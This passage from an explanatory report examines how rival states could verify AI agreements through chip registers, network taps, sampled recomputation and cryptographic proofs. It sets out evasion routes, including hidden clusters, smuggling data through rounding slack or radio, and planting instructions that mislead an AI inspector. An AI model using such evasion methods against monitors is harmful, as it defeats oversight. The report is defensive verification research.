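| 1A | The declared work happened as described | Submit a harmless model for the test and release another |
| 1B | The declared work complies with the rules | Declare the real model and hope that nobody notices a missing test |
| 2A | Declared clusters do no undeclared work | Train a second model in a known data centre and leave it out of the records |
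| 2B | There are no undeclared large clusters | Train the second model in a data centre the verifier doesn't know about |

A well-informed state that wanted to cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected. If the verifier had a 95% chance of catching a false declaration, a missing test or an unrecorded training run, but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the state would build the cluster. The system as a whole would then have only a 30% chance of catching the violation.

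A state could also split a prohibited training run evenly between a hidden cluster and unrecorded hours at a known one, so that neither half exceeded the limit on its own. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal below the overall limit, for example at half of it.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Baker and colleagues adapted their scheme from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. The IAEA checks that a state's declarations of nuclear material are correct (the material is as described) and complete (nothing is left out). Checking that declared computing happened as described (1A) corresponds to the first check, and looking for undeclared work and undeclared clusters (2A and 2B) to the second.

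The comparison works less well for compliance (1B). Once inspectors have measured the quantity and enrichment of a state's uranium, they know much of what they need to judge whether the state has kept to its limits. A verifier that has established exactly which model a state trained must still find out whether the model is dangerous, and passing behavioural tests is weak evidence that it is not. Baker and colleagues leave the design of good technical rules to others, so a verifier could achieve all four subgoals and still be enforcing a rule that does little to reduce the risk.

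Computing is also harder to account for than uranium. Uranium that inspectors miss is still there at the next inspection, but a computation leaves behind only records and results. Inspecting AI also carries a risk that counting fuel rods does not, because an inspector who examines a model's weights might copy them. Baker and colleagues therefore want the prover to declare its models and data through technology that lets the verifier test them without taking a copy.

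A limit on training computation also becomes less effective over time. According to *Beyond Training*, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three each year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. Baker and colleagues accept that no one can prevent violations of a fixed limit indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems long enough for people to understand them and prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

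### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers, three of them technical and three dependent on people. Each layer, if fully developed, could achieve all four subgoals on its own.

Security features built into AI chips would provide the most detailed evidence. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, stating which model, code and data produced the result. Chips could also stop working properly unless they received regular licences, which would make a hidden cluster useless. These features are hard to trust because the prover owns the chips and its allies may have designed them. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after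 a chip is made, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. Several companies already sell or plan versions of these features, and UK AISI has used some in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation chips will be secure enough.

Network taps, which record data passing between chips, could reveal jobs that a state had misdescribed or failed to declare. Because taps are separate from the AI chips, rival states could design them together and add them to existing data centres. Taps between servers would miss much of the traffic, while taps between individual chips would require changes to some of the fastest and most secret parts of the hardware. Encryption could also defeat them unless the state being checked shared its keys. No one has fully worked out how to confirm from the recorded data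 that a cluster ran only its declared job.

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature. If a cluster uses more power or time than its declared work should need, it may also be doing undeclared work. Sensors cannot show that the declared work is genuine, so the verifier would also rerun samples of it. Power use is a rough guide, because an AI chip may use from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity depending on the job. A prover could also pad its declared code with useless operations to explain the extra computing. The sensors might be simple, but monitoring every chip would take millions of them, and the methods for interpreting their readings are unfinished.

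Whistleblowers could expose any of the four kinds of cheating. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, and having them meet verifiers regularly in person, so that a state could not easily silence them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests financial rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such a programme needs no new technology, but it could fail if a state used only a few loyal people and watched them closely.

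Interviews can expose violations that staff try to hide, because their accounts may conflict. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff, so states could adopt interviews for AI quickly. Well-prepared staff might still lie convincingly. Scher proposes research into lie detection, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse the results.

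National intelligence agencies can look for all four kinds of cheating without the prover's cooperation, for example by intercepting communications or recruiting informants. They already do such work, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But their success is hard to predict, and other countries may struggle to check what they report.

Baker and colleagues expect the three layers that depend on people to provide some assurance with little preparation, but they think states could get around the technical layers until there is much more research. They base these conclusions on published work, 18 interviews with experts and their own search for weaknesses. They outline a plausible answer to every weakness they found, but few of these answers have been tested against a real attacker.

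### How much do extra layers help?

If each of the six layers has a 50% chance of catching a particular violation and the layers fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. Together, they would do better than a single layer that caught 95% of violations.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the violator has a method that defeats every layer at once. For each layer to have the same 50% success rate overall, it must catch 62.5% of violations in the remaining cases. The chance that all six layers miss a violation is then:

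0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^6 ≈ 0.20

Each layer would perform the same as before when tested separately, but together the layers would miss about 13 times as many violations. Adding more layers with the same weakness could not bring the share of missed violations below 20%.

Whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all become less effective if few people know about a project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but a future project might need far fewer as AI systems take over the engineering. The technical layers mainly monitor AI chips, so they would all be less effective if a state could train a model across thousands of consumer devices.

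A method that evades the technical layers of verification may make the violator easier to detect by other means. Training across thousands of consumer devices would probably involve many people, any of whom might talk. Tampering with chips might also require help from designers and technicians. A verifier would therefore gain more from combining technical layers with whistleblowers or intelligence than from adding another technical layer that relied on the same hardware.

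### Finding hidden data centres

Satellite or infrared images are the most obvious way to look for a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues count these only as a supplement to the six layers, because a state could build underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility. Hiding a data centre in these ways costs money and can create other evidence. For example, few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, and their employees are potential whistleblowers. Equipment suppliers' records and financial audits can also point to suspicious sites.

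Inspectors then need permission to enter. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets states call for short-notice inspections at any facility in a member state, which that state cannot refuse. No state has used this power, so including it in a treaty doesn't guarantee that governments would use it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that states should track AI chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and developers can increasingly split one training run across many smaller sites. Baker and colleagues similarly propose that inspectors check random samples of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction.

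How well random inspections would work depends on how many chips a violation needs. According to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If a state secretly diverted 5,000 of 4 million registered chips, inspectors would have to ask to see about 2,400, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was missing. If the state diverted only eight, they would have to ask to see about 1.25 million for the same chance.

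The calculation assumes that the register is complete and that no one can fake a chip's identity. Honest owners lose or scrap chips without recording it, so a few missing chips would prove little. The register would also lack chips sold before it existed, although inspectors might be able to trace many of them.

### Comparing the rules

The table below gives the main evidence a verifier would need for each of six kinds of rule, and how feasible verification looks when the prover is a state that wants to cheat.

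| Rule | Main evidence needed | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Declare where AI chips are | Inspectors' counts, cameras, manufacturing and sales records | Possible now for declared sites, if inspectors can enter |
| No training runs above a set size | Chip locations and an account of how each large site used its chips | Difficult; some useful tools could be ready within about two years |
| Authentic model evaluations | Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Basic versions soon, but not secure against a state |
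| Limits on how people use models | Records or filters wherever the model runs | Good against ordinary users, poor against a state running its own models |
| Restrictions on AI research | Whistleblowers, intelligence, reviews of code and experiments | Partly feasible for known organisations; small secret projects could escape |
| Limits on AI in weapons | Data used to train large military models | Mostly beyond these methods |

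**Chip locations.** Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. Chips might later report their own location by replying to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This would make visits unnecessary and could avoid revealing a chip's exact location. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could send the replies from elsewhere.

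**A cap on training runs.** After locating the chips, the verifier would exclude sites that are too small to matter and check how the others used their chips. It would need to show that too little chip time remained unexplained for a prohibited run, which would not require identifying every job. This becomes harder as data centres grow. If the verifier can account for 95% of the chip time at a site with 100,000 chips, the other 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running continuously. Over several months, that would be enough for a large-scale violation as Baker and colleagues define it.

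A cheaper approach, described by Scher and Thiergart, would be to arrange chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model efficiently across groups. This would need physical access and minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart also estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They still consider a cap difficult to verify overall, because more efficient algorithms and training across many sites would make violations easier to hide.

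A cap on training compute might not limit what models can do, even if everyone obeyed it. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that normally takes 10^26 operations of training but might need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each task. Developers could then produce a model with that ability under a cap of 10^25, even though the cap would prohibit the larger training run.

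**Authentic evaluations.** The verifier has to show that a state submitted the right model, that neither side could steal the other's secrets, and that the test measures something useful. Certificates from secure hardware could help confirm the model's identity, and hardware that ran only code both sides had approved could help protect secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon but doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. Secure hardware can't show whether the test measures something useful.

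**Limits on use.** *Beyond Training* assesses 20 mechanisms for governing models in use, such as request logs, output filters and limits on how many requests a customer can make. Companies already sell the underlying technology for 15 of them. The paper rates 13 as adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three as adequate against a user with a state's resources. It rates none as adequate against a state that runs the model itself, because such a state can switch off filters, alter logs or use its own computers. Reading the chain of thought has the same weakness, since whoever runs the model can hide the text.

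These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated the readiness of seven of the mechanisms and gave the same rating for five. The paper considers what companies offer or could soon offer, whereas a treaty could add inspectors, cameras and monitoring devices. The ratings therefore show that states could not rely on commercial safeguards alone, but they don't show that limits on use are impossible to verify.

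Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a few heavily guarded data centres and monitoring everything the model does there. This could work for models whose weights have never left those sites. Once someone has published or stolen the weights, a verifier would have to monitor every place that could run them.

**Restrictions on research.** Scher considers an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that limiting computing power alone would fail because better algorithms would make up for the missing chips. But research can be much harder to detect than training. He cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably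 find every cluster of that size.

However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret project might eventually need a large cluster to test its results. Scher's most useful suggestion for this problem is to review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for undisclosed methods. A team that invented an algorithm in secret would then risk discovery when it used the algorithm on a large scale, unless it did so only in its own hidden data centre.

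Scher lists 28 mechanisms. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence the best ways to find secret projects, and automated code reviews and monitoring of AI systems' work the best ways to check declared organisations. People able to advance frontier AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for a verifier to focus on. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, a secret project will need only computing, and watching human experts will reveal much less.

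These mechanisms would also have serious drawbacks. They include monitoring researchers' devices and reviewing papers before publication. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A rule against large training runs would affect far fewer people.

**Limits on weapons.** Baker and colleagues suggest that states could restrict large, specialised military models by limiting the use of weapons data in training. They also note that small-scale AI is often enough for a narrow military task. For example, a model that recognises vehicles from a drone might use too little computing to be detected through any of the six layers. Data centre records also wouldn't show whether a soldier approved a particular strike. An inspector could examine the drone, but its operator could change the software afterwards. An agreement on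 weapons would therefore need other evidence, such as records of how armed forces made individual decisions.

### Why the judgements differ

Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, though they say most of the methods they describe require years of research. Both can be true because inspectors can often substitute for missing technology. For example, an inspector can visit a chip that cannot securely report its location. Their optimism therefore depends on strong political support and on states letting inspectors in, and there would be much less reason for it without that access.

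The reports also use different standards for "ready". *Beyond Training* expects that in two to three years, companies will be able to use secure hardware to prove to customers which model answered them. This is mainly a judgement about when companies could offer the technology. Baker and colleagues see severe unsolved problems in the same kind of hardware, but they are judging whether it would withstand a hostile state with physical control of the chips. A regulator checking a cooperative company could reasonably rely on the two-to-three-year estimate, but a state making a treaty with a rival could not.

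The largest difference comes from how much computing a dangerous project needs. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for months, which a system with imperfect records and random inspections has a good chance of catching. Scher also considers experiments that use fewer than eight chips. If small experiments are dangerous on their own, no proposed method offers much assurance against a careful violator. If they become dangerous only when someone applies their results at large scale, monitoring large clusters could still prevent most of the harm. The evidence does not settle which is true, and Scher says no one has publicly established how far a shortage of computing limits frontier research.

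Where the reports agree, they should count as fewer than three separate opinions, because Scher co-wrote two of them and Baker and colleagues thank both Scher and Thiergart for comments. All three still give good reasons for starting with the chips. A chip register would help to verify a cap on training, and it would make hidden clusters harder to build whatever rule states adopt. States would also find it harder to create the register later, because each year's sales add chips that inspectors would have to trace.

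## How could a data centre's work be checked without exposing it?

A chip register can show where a state's AI chips are, but the verifier also needs to know what the chips are doing. No state would agree to the simplest check, copying everything that enters or leaves the data centre, because the copy would include customers' messages, military work and perhaps the models themselves. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system in which confidential data never leaves the building. The verifier receives only short codes computed from the data, which would no longer match if the data were changed. It picks some of the codes at random and learns whether the corresponding work matches what the state declared.

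The design assumes that each side is a covert adversary, meaning that it will cheat only if it expects to go undetected. The verifier therefore only has to be likely to catch a cheating state at least once, and doesn't have to make every violation impossible.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function is a program that turns any amount of data into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. One common type produces 256 bits whether the input is a single word or a feature film. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter of the input gives a completely different one. No one knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the data, or to find two inputs that share a hash.

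These properties let someone commit to data without revealing it. Suppose Ana writes down who she thinks will win an election, hashes the note and gives Ben the hash. After the election she shows him the note and he hashes it himself. If the two hashes match, he knows she hasn't changed her prediction. But if there were only two candidates and Ana wrote only a name, Ben could have hashed both names before the election and seen which one matched her hash.

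AI output has the same weakness. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time, and a model's vocabulary may contain about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 in advance and read every answer. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate how much text each hash needs to cover to prevent this. They assume an attacker has a chip that computes about 5 × 10^20 hashes a month and can narrow each token down to 1,000 plausible candidates. Seven tokens then have 1,000^7 = 10^21 possible combinations, which the chip could hash in about two months. Ten tokens have 10^30, which would take about two billion months.

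They therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 network packets together. Stock phrases, such as a standard refusal, would still be easy to guess unless the same bundle contained something the verifier could not predict.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose two states agree to run only registered models on their large clusters. A customer asks a model in one of these data centres to summarise a contract. In Cankaya's proposed system, the check would go as follows:

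1. The request arrives and the summary leaves through an optical cable. A network tap on the cable copies the traffic, divides it into bundles and hashes each one. The tap cannot tell a contract from a software update. This is deliberate, because a device that does so little is easier to inspect and harder to hack.
2. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier. A splitter, made of glass fibres fused together, gives the prover an identical copy of the signal. The prover computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, which confirms that the tap is sending nothing else. It keeps the original data, along with notes on which hashes belong to which job.
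3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including one that covers part of the summary. The prover could not have known which ones the verifier would pick, and it cannot alter the data now without changing the hash.
4. The prover loads the original data, the model and its settings into a sealed checking facility inside its own data centre. Computers there confirm that the data gives the recorded hash. They then run the declared model on the customer's request to see whether it produces the recorded summary.
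5. If everything matches, the facility sends out only the hashes it checked. If something doesn't match, it can point to the hashes that failed.

The verifier learns that a piece of work matched its declaration, but not that the work involved a contract. Arms-control researchers have built similar systems that analyse a nuclear warhead's radiation and show the inspector only whether the warhead passes.

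Neither state would trust a checking computer supplied by the other. Cankaya proposes putting at least three separate sets of computers in the facility, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the building only if they agree. A rigged computer could therefore block a verdict but not forge one. Deliberately blocking a verdict could still leak a single bit of information, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

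Running a large model quickly also takes AI chips that are too complex for anyone to vouch for. Each party would pair these chips with a much simpler computer that it trusts. The simple computer would send the chips the customer's request without the recorded answer, then check whether their output matches that answer. A compromised chip therefore couldn't fake a match by copying the recorded answer.

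A prover that cannot produce data matching the hash fails the check outright. If it produces the data but recomputation gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the model, or a stray particle may have flipped a bit in a chip, and the verifier cannot tell which from the mismatch alone. Cankaya leaves open how the two states should investigate such cases. The system could not work as part of a treaty without an agreed procedure, because the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, and the checks would deter no one if it accepted every excuse.

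### How many checks are enough?

Recomputing everything would take roughly as much computing as the original work, so the system relies on random samples. If the prover has misreported a share f of its records and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the records are false, the probability that n random checks all miss them is (1 − f)^n. When 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and 459 checks have about a 99% chance.

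| Share of records misreported | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, provided that total is much larger than the sample. The same 459 checks are enough whether a data centre answers a million requests a day or ten billion, so the approach is practical for very large clusters.

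The calculation assumes that the choice of sample is truly random and comes after the prover has committed to its records. If the prover could predict the sample, it would put its false records elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that the records are complete, because no sample can include work that never passed a tap.

The formula also assumes that checks are never wrong. If each check had only a 50% chance of recognising a false record, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of detecting a 1% violation, instead of 95%. False alarms could do more damage. If one honest record in 1,000 failed its check by accident, an audit of 300 records would wrongly accuse an honest state 26% of the time.

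Sampling is good at catching violations that recur. Suppose a state misreports 0.01% of its records every day and the verifier makes 300 checks a day. The chance of catching a misreported record is 3% on any one day, but it rises to 95% over 100 days. A single forbidden request among ten billion would almost certainly go unnoticed. Sampling therefore suits rules about activities that take a lot of computing, but does little to enforce rules meant to prevent a single disastrous answer.

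### Why the same model gives different numbers

Step 4 works only if the same model, given the same request, produces the same result twice. Often the results differ slightly. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

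An AI chip performs a vast number of additions in parallel. Their order depends on the chip's circuits, the software, and the batch size, which is how many requests the chip processes together. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and even a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model outputs. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

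An approximate match may not be good enough, because a dishonest prover could hide information in any small differences the verifier tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even a good statistical check would leave room to hide about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The estimate is a worst case that assumes the prover controls every answer the cluster sends.

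*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. When the chip type, software, model and batch size stayed the same, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit. Two A100 chips rented from different cloud companies also gave identical results. An A100 and an H100 did not, because their circuits group additions differently.

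The exception was a few routines for models with compressed weights. In these, parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and that order can change from run to run. A treaty could require provers to avoid such routines, since alternatives exist.

For everything else, a verifier can reproduce the result exactly if the prover records five facts:

- the type of chip
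- the exact weights, in the format used
- how the prover divided the model among its chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

### Rounding as evidence

Once the verifier can predict the rounding errors, a false statement about the chip, the software or the weights would usually show up in the last digits of the results. The batch size is especially useful for finding hidden work. If a prover declares that a chip handled 32 requests together but secretly adds eight more, the extra requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and so change the last digits of the declared answers.

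Changing the batch size doesn't always change the results. In Cankaya's tests, some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and for prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference to the stage in which the model reads the prompt. Some developers also use software that gives the same result for every batch size, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does for its V4 models. Such software makes verification by recomputation simpler but removes the evidence of extra requests, so a treaty might have to forbid it.

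A verifier that doesn't have the same chips as the prover can replay the work on a different chip and check whether the results roughly match, but this is a poor substitute for replaying it on the same chip. When Cankaya tried this with an A100 and an H100, a change in how the weights were compressed was clearly visible, at more than 20 times the normal difference between the chips, while a change in batch size was indistinguishable from that difference.

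Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator, a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding step of an Nvidia chip. The tests used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The emulator exactly reproduced the output of one main type of model component on four kinds of chip (A100, L40, L40S and H100) when the chips used an open Nvidia software library. It also matched all 71 million values from the model's more complicated attention component, as well as complete passes through the model for two short inputs on an A100.

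The emulator was less accurate with the closed Nvidia library that standard software uses. On the H100, 37.9% of the values in one step differed for an input of 100 tokens, because the library switched to a routine whose workings are secret. On the L40, some steps also differed for long inputs. Most of these differences were in the last digit or two, but an exact check would still have failed. Cankaya expects the approach to extend to other makers' chips and to the larger mixture-of-experts models that most leading developers use, in which only part of the network handles each token. Neither extension has been demonstrated yet.

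Recomputation seems to need a manageable number of processors. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Checking 3,200 requests a day, with an average of 6,000 tokens each, would take about three server processors and give a 96% chance of detecting a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records. For 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens, the paper gives an estimate of about 275 processors, but this seems to be based on processors that always run at full speed. At the 60% used for the smaller estimate, the number would be about 460. Emulating the rounding multiplies the work by at least ten, so realistic minimums are about 30 processors for the smaller workload and 4,600 for the larger. Even 4,600 is small for a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, and the number would not grow with the size of the data centre.

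### Proving which model is running

Exact recomputation also shows which model produced an answer, because different weights would almost certainly produce different numbers. Showing which model is running is useful outside treaties too, to customers who rely on an audit and to developers who worry about insider tampering. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting that the research organisation held with the Center for AI Safety on 17 May, singles out this task as achievable with current methods and commercially useful. It quotes a public commitment by Anthropic to develop a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs to tie them to a specific set of weights.

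Secure chips that certify what they run are the most developed alternative to recomputation. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, customers have to rely on the manufacturer to protect the secret keys and on the chip's limited physical defences. The current technology is also generally impractical for the largest models, which take up several terabytes of memory.

Cankaya's system overview argues that rival states should not try to develop complex chips that both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding a component or altering the layout. The change is nearly impossible to see, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

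A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for trusted hardware. It is a mathematical proof that a calculation with hidden inputs gave a stated result, and anyone can check it without seeing those inputs. A developer could use one to prove that a model whose weights it had committed to produced an answer, while keeping the weights secret. The obstacle is the computing time needed to produce the proof. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

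Proofs this slow are still useful if the verifier checks only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a cluster of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that the prover had misreported less than 0.028% of its requests. Cankaya expects each proof to require about ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger, but that estimate extrapolates far beyond the models tested. The proofs use whole numbers, so they do not yet reproduce the rounding of a real AI chip.

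### A cheaper proof with a narrower promise

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that falls between a full proof and a recomputation. In its example, a hospital sends a patient's record to a model on a rented server and wants to know that the server ran that model properly. The server commits to the intermediate results from every layer of the model. The hospital then asks about a few of those results and can check the answers in milliseconds without an AI chip of its own.

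The commitment uses polynomials instead of ordinary hashes. Suppose the results are 3 and 5. The server finds a polynomial that equals 3 at X = 1 and 5 at X = 2, which is f(X) = 2X + 1. It then commits to the value of f at a secret point. If that point is 10, the value is 21. In the real scheme, the server can calculate this value only in encoded form and never learns the secret point.

To prove later that the second result was 5, the server uses the fact that f(X) − 5 = 2X − 4 = 2(X − 2). Because the formula divides evenly by X − 2, the server can supply the quotient, 2. The hospital checks in encoded form that it fits the committed value:

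21 − 5 = 2 × (10 − 2)

If the server falsely claimed that the second result was 6, it would have to divide 2X − 5 by X − 2, which leaves a remainder. But a server that knew the secret point was 10 could make almost any false result pass the check. For example, it could pass off 13 as the second result by giving 1 as the quotient, because 21 − 13 = 1 × (10 − 2). The scheme therefore needs a trusted setup, in which someone creates the secret point and then destroys it. *TensorCommitments* uses formulas with several variables, which suit the grids of numbers inside a model and are faster to compute.

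A valid commitment shows only that the server has not changed its numbers since making it. The server could have committed to the results of a cheaper model, so the hospital also recalculates some of the numbers from the model's weights and the committed results that feed into them. The chance of catching a false run depends on how often the hospital picks an affected layer, what share of that layer's numbers are wrong and how many it samples. If it picks the affected layer half the time, 1% of that layer's numbers are wrong and it samples 300 numbers from the layer, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.99^300), or about 48%.

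In tests on LLaMA2-13B, an older open model, the scheme added 98.6 milliseconds (0.97%) to a calculation of about 10 seconds. Checking took another 12 milliseconds. The scheme detected 96.02% of the attacks, compared with 82.59% for the best earlier method of its kind, which also required the verifier to rerun the model. If the attacker knew how the verifier chose its layers, 4% to 11% of the attacks that changed the answer went undetected, depending on how much the verifier randomised its choice.

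Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme does not prove that the whole calculation was correct. The verifier also needs the model's weights to recalculate the sampled numbers. This works when a hospital rents a server to run an open model, but not for a treaty, because a state would not give a rival the weights of its most advanced model.

| Method | Who sees the weights | What the verifier has to trust | Main weakness |
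|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation in a sealed facility | Computers inside the facility | Its own computers there, and complete records | The facility itself is a target |
| Secure chips | The prover's chips | The manufacturer and its keys | Physical attacks; very large models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Only the prover | The mathematics | Slow, and no match yet for real rounding |
| *TensorCommitments* | The prover and the verifier | The one-time setup | Checks only a sample of each calculation |

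### What could get past the taps

The design depends on all communication passing through the taps. A prover might send information out by radio or through the power lines, or hide it in the timing and order of ordinary network packets. The proposed tap counters this hiding by overwriting unused parts of each packet and releasing packets on a fixed schedule. To guard against radio and power-line transmission, the verifier would need shielding, filters and sensors around the building.

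Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep hidden communication below about 1,000 bits a second than to eliminate it. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years, but a password or a short answer would take less than a second. The limit would therefore protect well against model theft but poorly against a secret job whose valuable result is short. The design also doesn't limit what a prover can hide in incoming data, since users' prompts can contain anything.

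A tap at the edge of the data centre also misses everything that stays inside, so the prover could run a forbidden job and leave the results on its own disks. To detect this, the verifier could account for the chips' time, using recomputation to confirm how much of it the declared work needed. The verifier could also make the prover fill a machine's memory with random data, then request pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that answers correctly and fast enough has no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers this way would take tens of minutes and filling their disks hours, so the verifier could run this check only occasionally.

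Taps on the internal cables would give more direct evidence, but the traffic there is enormous and very sensitive to delay. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, expects that verifiers would have to record random samples of this traffic. Many of the shortest connections use copper cables, whose signals a simple glass splitter cannot copy. Tapping them would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and it would take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

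These gaps matter most for training. When a model answers users, every request and reply crosses the boundary and is a convenient unit to check. A training run may exchange data among thousands of chips for months but send out almost nothing. To monitor it, the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or tap the internal cables. Recomputation is also less developed for training. Cankaya's emulator covers only inference, and training software more often adds numbers in an order that changes from run to run. Developers can avoid this, as DeepSeek has, but no one has demonstrated an exact check of a large training run by an outsider. A treaty that limited training would therefore depend on the least tested part of the system.

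The checking facility may be the hardest part for a prover to accept, because it would hold model weights and customers' data next to programmable computers that the verifier controls. Cankaya tolerates a small leak from the data centre to the prover's agents outside, but almost none from the facility to the verifier, because a few bits of the right secret could be valuable. The facility might fit in three server racks, so it would be practical to guard closely. The system overview leaves open how to install the computers, supply them with power and feed in new software without letting secrets leak.

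The verdicts could also reveal too much. Checking whether a model is on an approved list needs only a yes or no. Checking whether a customer used it for something forbidden requires judgement, which Cankaya suggests AI inspectors inside the facility could provide. One existing design limits such an inspector to answering "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits, but a verifier that could ask millions of questions of its choice could gradually reconstruct a secret, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions as well as the form of the answers. The text under inspection might also contain instructions designed to mislead the inspector.

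### Prototypes and costs

Most of the components exist, but no one has reported a working version of the whole system. The German stock exchange uses 60 specialised devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and other researchers have built devices that remove hidden signals from packets at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a combined device but have run it only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than a single cable of the kind it would monitor. They expect a hardware demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

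Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared ways of tapping data-centre cables and run initial experiments on wiping memory. The memory work, which Cankaya describes as early-stage, is not a pilot of the full system. A central question for Amodo is whether the fastest optical links still work reliably when a splitter diverts some of their light. If they don't, verifiers might be limited to taps at the boundary. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype for recomputing a model's outputs despite rounding differences. The organisers concluded that many of the methods discussed were not yet ready for use at scale.

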